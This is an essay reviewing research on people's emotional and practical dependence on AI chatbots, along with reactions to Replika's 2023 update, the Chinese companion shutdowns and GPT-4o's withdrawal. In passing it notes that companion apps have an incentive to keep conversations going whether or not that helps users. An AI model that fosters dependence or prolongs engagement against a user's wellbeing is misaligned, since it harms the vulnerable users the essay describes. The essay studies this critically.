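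The emotional item is based on a scale of dependence on other people, which Fang and colleagues adapted for their trial of ChatGPT. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* mentions a scale of problematic use that includes failed attempts to cut back. The practical item is from a short scale for university students that Wilter Morales-García and colleagues published in 2024. Another item on that scale is about feeling unprotected without AI, which sounds more emotional than practical. A student who worries about deadlines could therefore score about the same as one who turns to AI for reassurance. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* raises the same concern about several other scales.

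Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found so many mismatches between the concepts being studied and the survey questions that they regrouped the studies by the questions. In this regrouping, compulsive use was associated with depression, social anxiety and a wish to escape; emotional dependence with loneliness, anxiety about relationships and seeing the AI as human; and over-reliance on AI for thinking with academic stress and trust in AI. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, and more than half sampled students, so they provide little evidence on whether any of these problems grow with use.

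### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, followed people for four weeks, long enough to look for growth in dependence. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The 981 people who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

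Neither the voice nor the topic significantly affected emotional dependence, problematic use, loneliness or time spent with other people. But participants who chose to use ChatGPT for longer were more dependent on it and lonelier at the end of the month, and they socialized less. Participants who trusted it more were also more dependent on it.

An earlier version of the paper reported that voice users became less dependent than people who typed. It compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot, which can mislead when the voice itself changes how long people stay. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, so someone who typed for six minutes was unusually keen compared with a typical voice user who talked for that long. Comparing the two can make voice seem to protect against dependence even if it has no effect.

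The finding about heavier use isn't evidence that it causes dependence either, because participants chose how much extra time to spend. A person who generally leans on others for reassurance might both talk for longer and become more dependent. The researchers adjusted for each person's earlier score, but this removes only part of the problem. Suppose a participant's relationship ends in the second week, and she starts talking to ChatGPT for half an hour a day and comes to need it. If the breakup increased both her use and her dependence, adjusting for a score recorded before it happened can't account for its effect.

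People who trust ChatGPT may let themselves depend on it, but people who need it may also persuade themselves that it deserves their trust. To find out whether time with a chatbot causes dependence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to talk to one for either five or thirty minutes a day for months.

Most participants showed little emotional dependence after a week, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so most people did little more than the study required. Dependence was first measured at one week, so the trial would miss any that developed in the first few days.

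Dropout is a bigger concern. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that the trial recruited 2,539 people, so more than 60% did not complete it. People may have left because they were bored, busy or uncomfortable with how the conversations affected them, and each reason would bias the results differently.

### The heaviest users

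Phang and colleagues also studied how people used ChatGPT when nobody was paying them. They had a language model label more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as seeking support or expressing affection. To protect users' privacy, no person read the conversations.

Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Most of the labelled signs of emotional use appeared in fewer than 1% of the typical user's conversations, or in none. In the top tenth of users, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

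The researchers followed these heavy users for up to three months. Among those who used voice on at least 14 days, signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or became less common, though they increased in a small group. So heavy use doesn't usually seem to become steadily more emotional.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. People entered the heavy-user group on a day when they were among the 1,000 most active voice users. If some of them were also unusually emotional that day, their return to normal would look like a decline. Emotional language is also only a rough sign of dependence. Someone could use an assistant all day for tax questions, express no affection and still struggle without it.

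This concentration limits what the trial by Fang and colleagues can show. Its nine groups had about 109 people each. If an engaging voice made one person in 100 seriously dependent, we would expect about one such case in each group that used it, too few to distinguish from chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that the choice of voice has no large effect on most people than that it is harmless to everyone.

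When Phang and colleagues divided the trial's participants into ten groups by total use, the group with the heaviest use had significant increases in dependence and problematic use. The most common condition in that group was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. An appealing voice may lead some people to talk for longer, and longer use may then make them dependent. But participants chose how long to talk, so this comparison can't establish that longer use caused the dependence.

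### Does loneliness come first?

Dependence can also be a loop in which lonely people turn to a chatbot, see less of other people and become lonelier. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn looked for this loop in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (*Psychological Science*, 2026). They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Each time, they asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

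A *cross-lagged* design tests both directions by checking whether each thing predicts later levels of the other. In simplified form:

later chatbot use = a × earlier chatbot use + b × earlier loneliness

later loneliness = c × earlier loneliness + d × earlier chatbot use

The terms with a and c account for people's tendency to stay as they were. If b is positive, lonelier people later use chatbots more than their earlier use predicts. If d is positive, people who use chatbots more later feel lonelier than their earlier loneliness predicts. A loop in which loneliness and chatbot use each lead to more of the other requires both b and d to be positive.

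When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more, and chatbot use also predicted greater isolation later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* links the disagreement to how stable the two measures are. How isolated people feel can change a lot from one season to the next, but their overall connection to others probably changes slowly. If a score hardly changes in a year, there is little change for chatbot use to predict. The measures also cover different things, so someone could feel emotionally cut off while seeing as many friends as before.

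Chance also affects answers to a single question more. A man who is lonely all year, and uses a chatbot for that reason, might answer the first survey on a good day. If his score is back to normal by the second survey, the chatbot appears to have made him lonelier. Comparing each person with their own usual level reduces this error. So does averaging several questions, which is a reason to trust the broader scale more on whether chatbots cause loneliness. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

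Average use also does not show a strong loop in which loneliness and chatbot use feed each other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that between 26% and 30% of participants used chatbots socially at each survey and that average frequency did not change significantly. If the loop were strong in many people, use should have risen over the year. A loop in a few people would be much harder to see, particularly as only 979 people answered all four surveys.

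The time between surveys may also matter. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) reports six surveys of 753 Finnish adults, comparing each person's answers with their own usual levels. When people's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual, but neither change predicted the other 6 or 12 months later. If chatbots have similar effects, a feedback loop between use and loneliness might start and end within weeks, and surveys four months apart would capture only part of it.

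Trials can avoid the question of which came first because researchers decide who uses what. In the three-week Replika trial, people assigned to the app ended with about the same social health as people assigned to word games. In the four-week British trial, people who used warm models ended up no lonelier than people who used cold ones. But both trials were much shorter than the interval between Folk and Dunn's surveys, so they could have missed a slow effect.

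### Confiding more and feeling worse

Character.AI users who used chatbots for companionship tended to report lower well-being in a study by Zhang and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The link was stronger among people who used the chatbots more intensively, disclosed more to them or had little support from other people. The result for disclosure differs from the usual pattern, in which people generally feel better when they confide in others.

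According to Stanford University (2026), Zhang and Zhao suggest that a chatbot can't share personal experiences in return and may respond badly to emotionally difficult subjects. The first point fits social penetration theory. Companion apps also have an incentive to keep the conversation going whether or not it helps.

Confiding in a chatbot goes with lower well-being, while confiding in friends goes with higher well-being. Unhappy people have more to confide, but that can't fully explain the difference, because they confide in friends too. Some people may confide in a chatbot because they have no friend to tell. Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship. The data are therefore consistent both with confiding in a chatbot doing harm and with it being a sign of existing trouble.

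Confiding did not predict intensive use in the same team's year-long survey, so it is also unclear whether confiding leads to heavier use. Ruth's talks about her sister may be a better sign of how she is feeling than of how dependent she will be next year.

### The case against calling it addiction

Some psychologists think researchers have been too quick to use clinical terms. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They concluded that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

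Their argument depends on strict definitions. Dolan explains that in attachment theory, a bond counts as attachment only if the person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Someone who talks to Replika every evening may meet the first two conditions without meeting the others. Behavioural addiction requires a loss of control, with the habit crowding out other parts of life or continuing despite real harm. Heavy use, fondness and using a chatbot to calm down don't meet that standard.

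By this standard, much of the evidence on long use is weaker than it first appears. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of people came to want their AI more while liking it less, but did not show that these people had lost control of their use. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, average scores were near the bottom of the scale. Many ordinary attachments would also look alarming on an addiction questionnaire. For example, a keen reader might agree that she loses track of time with novels, thinks about them at work and has failed to cut down.

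The review has its own limits. Impram and colleagues assessed physical robots, scripted chatbots and apps built on language models separately, which left few of the 12 studies in each group, and they did not claim to have found every relevant study. They had also lost the detailed records of their original search and had to reconstruct the set of studies. More importantly, a study that didn't measure loss of control can't show that nobody experienced it. The review gives good grounds for avoiding the word "addiction" for typical users, but it doesn't rule out serious problems in a minority.

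*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed Reddit posts by people who described their own use as addictive. It identified people absorbed in escapist roleplay, people who treated the chatbot as a companion, and people who kept asking questions long after they had meant to stop. The last group shows that someone can lose control of their use without feeling affection for the chatbot. Such posts can establish that some people have the problem but not how common it is, because people who feel fine about their chatbot have little reason to post.

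People who fear rejection may be more at risk. PsyPost's article on attachment anxiety describes a survey in which such people reported more problematic use, especially if they also tended to see AI as human. This survey also can't show whether the fear or the problematic use came first, but it fits the finding by Fang and colleagues that people differed far more by their own habits than by the version of ChatGPT they received.

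OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This is the best-known estimate of how many people show signs of trouble. OpenAI had announced more than 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition and on error-prone software for detecting rare conversations. Even so, it shows that the sceptics could be right about nearly everyone while many people still need help.

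### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Practical dependence is probably more common than emotional dependence, and existing scales are poor at detecting it. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly what dependence meant to them. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent, but they did not score as dependent on the established questionnaires.

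The young adults described dependence as a combination of constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing work over to the chatbot. Emotion played a much smaller part. On a scale from 1 to 5, self-described dependent users typically gave a 5 to using chatbots to make life easier, but only a 2 to using them to manage feelings. The other participants typically answered 4 and 1. Dependent users did, however, care more than the others about how the chatbot validated their thoughts and feelings.

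Many participants thought that abilities weaken when people stop using them, and some said they felt inadequate as a result. This suggests how practical dependence could grow over months. For example, Ruth lets the assistant handle a difficult return because it is faster. The next difficult return then takes her longer than it used to, so she has more reason to hand it over. After a year, she may doubt that she can do one at all. This can happen even if she never likes the assistant or thinks about it in the evenings.

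A questionnaire modelled on addiction would not detect dependence in Ruth. Such questionnaires measure craving, distress and failed attempts to stop, and she has no reason to experience any of these while the service works and nobody asks her to stop. Experiments in which people give up their assistant for a while test dependence more directly.

People use "dependent" loosely. Some of the 74 may have meant it the way people say they depend on their car, without thinking they have a problem. Milton and colleagues recruited partly through a newsletter for interns. Their study was a single survey, so it can't show that skills actually declined. Participants who called themselves dependent reported a greater increase in use over time, but they were relying on memory.

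Whether practical dependence is bad depends on what the person gives up. Few accountants regret getting slower at long division, but Ruth's case is more worrying because she needs her own knowledge of tax to notice the assistant's mistakes. If she loses that knowledge, her trust could become less accurate even though the assistant hasn't changed.

### What companies and lawmakers do about it

OpenAI now includes emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models. The tests measure how a model responds to someone who seems attached to it at the expense of other relationships, obligations or their own well-being. If a user says they would rather talk to AI than to people, for example, a good reply is kind but encourages them to keep up with the people in their life. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of a set of difficult test conversations,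 up from 50% for the previous version.

That is a large improvement in the replies, but we don't know how it affected users. A user might take the advice and call a friend, or might find such a considerate reply another reason to keep talking. To learn which is more common, OpenAI would have to compare users of the old and new models over weeks.

Lawmakers have mostly required reminders. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to give reminders by default to users the operator knows are minors. At least every three hours of continuous use, the chatbot must tell them that it is not human and that they should take a break. The law also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires companion chatbots to notify both adults and minors that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation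 and every three hours after that. OpenAI added its own break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025.

A reminder shown after three hours of continuous use will reach only some of the people the research suggests are at risk. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so even the group with rising dependence would rarely have seen one. Ruth, who opens her assistant twenty times a day for a minute or two, would never see one. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may also address the wrong belief, since many people who feel attached to one already know this.

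By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a trial comparing chatbot users who got break reminders for several weeks with users who got none. The closest evidence comes from trials that made the chatbot more distant instead. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, a neutral, deliberately professional voice made no significant difference to dependence after four weeks. In the British trial, however, people with colder models were less sad when the week's conversations ended. The British researchers changed the model's manner much more thoroughly, so a few instructions to be professional may have been too weak.

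Other measures are at an earlier stage. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University project that aims to detect unhealthy attachments early and eventually to warn users or change how the chatbot responds. The team is studying court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Simulations could let developers test many versions of a warning quickly and without risk to anyone. But an artificial user can't become dependent, so a warning that works in simulation would still need a trial with people, long enough to see whether they get used to it and start ignoring it.

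## How do people react when the agent is changed or taken away?

Most of the people studied so far still had their agent, and it is hard to know how much you would miss something you still have. Losing the agent is a more direct test of what long use has done to people, because each effect should produce a different reaction. Someone who has merely got used to an agent should hardly notice, or switch to another within days. Someone attached to it should grieve and find little comfort in a replacement that works just as well. Someone who depends on it for tasks should struggle with them until another assistant can take over.

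Ruth's unease during the outage could come from either attachment or practical dependence. If the service closed for good and she was content with a competing service a week later, attachment would look much less likely. Companies run a rough version of this test whenever they change or close an agent that people have used for months.

### Replika's change of character

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors. The company responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had flirted back the week before now replied "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak, and moderators of Replika's Reddit forums posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

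De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the tone of each post and searched for words about mental health and refunds.

| Posts in Replika forums | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
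| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Total mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Total mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

To check that the update was responsible, the researchers compared two other periods. The share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points after the update, but fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points after Replika released an unrelated feature in June 2023. So the reaction was neither seasonal nor typical of updates.

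Some of the reaction looks like grief. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad, and found that 40 linked the sadness to the user having lost their Replika altogether. But five times as many posts mentioned refunds as mentioned mental health problems. Many users had also lost something they had bought, since erotic role-play was a paid feature and a lifetime subscription cost $300.

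The study compares posts rather than following the same users from January onwards, so it can't show that anyone's mood worsened. The number of posts quadrupled, and some of the new ones probably came from people who rarely wrote when they were happy. The data also end in February, before the company reversed the change, so they can't show how long the distress lasted.

### Imagined losses

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they used or loved had ceased to exist, and to rate separately how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn. They expected losing Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing their favourite app (both about 75 out of 100), but they expected to mourn Replika more. Mourning scores averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. This is the paper's best evidence that users feel more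 than a customer's annoyance, because the same people distinguished the two feelings. However, the participants were keen users recruited from Replika's official forums.

To test whether a change of personality causes such feelings, the researchers randomly assigned 320 companion app users to imagine different updates. Those whose imagined companion turned cold and rejected them rated how much they would mourn at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The option of returning to the old version reduced the rating from 51 to 39.

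Even updates that improved a companion could upset users. Among another 302 users, the mourning score was 14 for no change, 21 for a companion that understood language better, and 40 for one that had become capable of loving hundreds of other users at once, although participants agreed that this last companion was technically better. People seem to care about whether an update changes the relationship, not just whether it improves the software. But these experiments involved no real losses, and people tend to overestimate how long a future loss will upset them.

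### Companions that closed

Soulmate AI, a rival of Replika, closed in September 2023. Jaime Banks found that its users variously understood the closure as the deletion of a program, a departure or a death. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined posts about such endings in several online communities and likewise found that distress depended more on how users interpreted the change than on the technical change itself. Users who thought the loss might be reversible could get stuck trying to bring the old personality back.

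A much larger closure followed in China. In April 2026, five state agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, that forbid companion services to induce emotional dependence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed companion services. According to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), Alibaba removed Qwen's companions on 15 July, while ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move theirs to a sister app.

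*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 89 discussions on RedNote, a Chinese social network, about the closures, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some users kept their old accounts open in case the companion came back. Others copied its personality, chat history and voice recordings to another service, or rebuilt it on their own computers. They often found the copy had the right memories but felt like someone else.

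These reactions suggest more than practical dependence, because a user who only needed a chatbot to talk to should have been content with a new one. One woman told Sixth Tone that she had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with an agent she had modelled on a former boyfriend. After the shutdown, she moved her data to the sister app and then paid for another version elsewhere, but neither felt the same.

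Yuan and colleagues set out to understand such reactions, not to measure how common they are. They also lost some of the most relevant discussions, because 14 of the 34 they had selected from after the shutdown were no longer public when they collected the data. People who were little affected probably never started a discussion. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) quotes a 22-year-old designer who had relied on AI for support in a new city but said she was not very attached to it. She may be closer to the typical user than the people who cried for days.

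### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users of ChatGPT, a general assistant, also protested when OpenAI changed its model. In August 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o, which many had found warmer. Thousands objected under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026. In the days before, some people were making their own substitutes, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into newer models, but users with AI companions told Semafor that some were still in mourning.

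In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work. Others wrote as if a friend had died, and one regretted not having had the chance to say goodbye to the model, which they had named "Hugh". Participants in the four-week British trial did have the chance to say goodbye, and many did so.

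The protest was also about how OpenAI treated its customers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 #Keep4o posts by theme. The largest group of themes, with 30% of the posts, covered users' experiences of GPT-4o and whether they could trust the company. Another 11% concerned the campaign itself. People who wrote about short notice or broken promises may have been grieving, but a loyal customer of any product might make the same complaints.

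De Freitas and colleagues later used 54,861 Reddit posts to compare reactions to the GPT-5 release and the Replika update. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums and from 13% to 38% in the Replika ones. The daily counts in the earlier Replika paper imply a starting share of about 25%, not 13%, so the size of the jump depends on how researchers select and classify posts. The larger reaction to Replika fits the idea that people mourn a companion more than an assistant. But Replika's users also lost a specific feature without warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance.

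Many protesters complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes that these models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. If the paper is right, users may have missed GPT-4o more because its manner was familiar than because it was kinder. That would suggest they were attached to a particular agent, although a test of empathy could also miss what users valued.

### Two weeks without AI

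When an assistant is taken away, people who used it mainly for work may lose something less obvious than a companion. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All had used ChatGPT for at least a month and for at least 15 minutes a day. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and only 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

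Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (β = −0.10), a small effect that would move an average person to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Their daily reports showed contact with more people. The average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, but it grew over the two weeks.

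Asking people for help instead of AI could explain part of this. If Ruth asks the assistant about a tax rule rather than her colleague, she may miss hearing about his holiday or arranging lunch with him, even if she feels no affection for the assistant. In the experiment, about 8% of the two-week group's written answers described turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others mentioned having more free time or being less distracted, so asking people for help is probably only part of the explanation.

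The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. This suggests an assistant may replace more human contact as it becomes part of a person's routine. However, Zhao and colleagues could not randomly assign account age, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This doesn't show that the benefit grew, because the earlier figure is an average over the full two weeks and only 442 people answered the later survey. The two-week group also said they were using AI less, but the difference was not significant in the usage data that 326 people shared.

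Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. The two-week group was also less likely to drop out. About 86% completed the experiment's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who had much less money at stake. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the difference in dropout.

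Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state in the experiment, but this is weak evidence that people don't grieve the loss of an AI. The researchers accepted only people willing to abstain for $40 a week, which would exclude many of those most attached to an AI. Participants also knew they would get ChatGPT back, and the questions about emotion covered their general mood, not whether they missed it.

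The study also doesn't settle how much people depended on AI for tasks. The two groups worked similar hours, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much they got done. About 19% of those who finished the two-week condition broke the rules at least once, despite an $80 bonus for complying. They may have found AI hard to give up or had a deadline.

### Telling grief from a complaint

People who post about losing an AI companion are a small and unusual part of those who have used one. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a survey in Britain and the United States in which people aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to feel an emotional bond with an AI, and fewer than 10% of them did. Most people assigned to use Replika for three weeks stopped when the trial ended. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had posted once about GPT-4o, there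 would have been 80,000 posts, more than researchers have analysed. So even a very large number of posts can't show that severe grief is common.

It is also hard to tell from a post whether the writer is grieving, angry about losing a product, or worried about getting work done. People's reactions to different remedies would be more informative.

| Remedy | Someone mourning a companion | Someone angry about a product | Someone who needs it for tasks |
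| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A full refund | Little comfort | Much less angry | Little help |
| An equally capable agent with a different personality | Still misses the old one | Mostly satisfied | Recovers after some practice |
| The old agent restored | Relieved, if it seems the same | Satisfied, though perhaps wary of the company | Works as before |

The most useful test would be to replace the agent with one that has a different personality. We would learn least from restoring the agent, because that should help everyone. Restoring it may also not end the anger. The newsletter *Goodreads, bleak spam and bad dating apps* reports that people kept accusing Replika of censorship after it reversed its decision.

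A company that had already decided to withdraw a model could run this test without taking anything else away from users. It could survey a random sample of all users before the announcement, randomly offer them different replacements or a refund, and track their mood and work for several months. Because the sample would include people who never complain, it would show how common grief is.

Researchers could also separate the value of the help from the value of the bond by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up all AI for two weeks, and how much to swap their own assistant for an equally good one that knew just as much about them but had a different personality. In tax season, Ruth might ask for $500 to give up AI but nothing to swap assistants. Someone in love with an AI companion might refuse to swap at any price.
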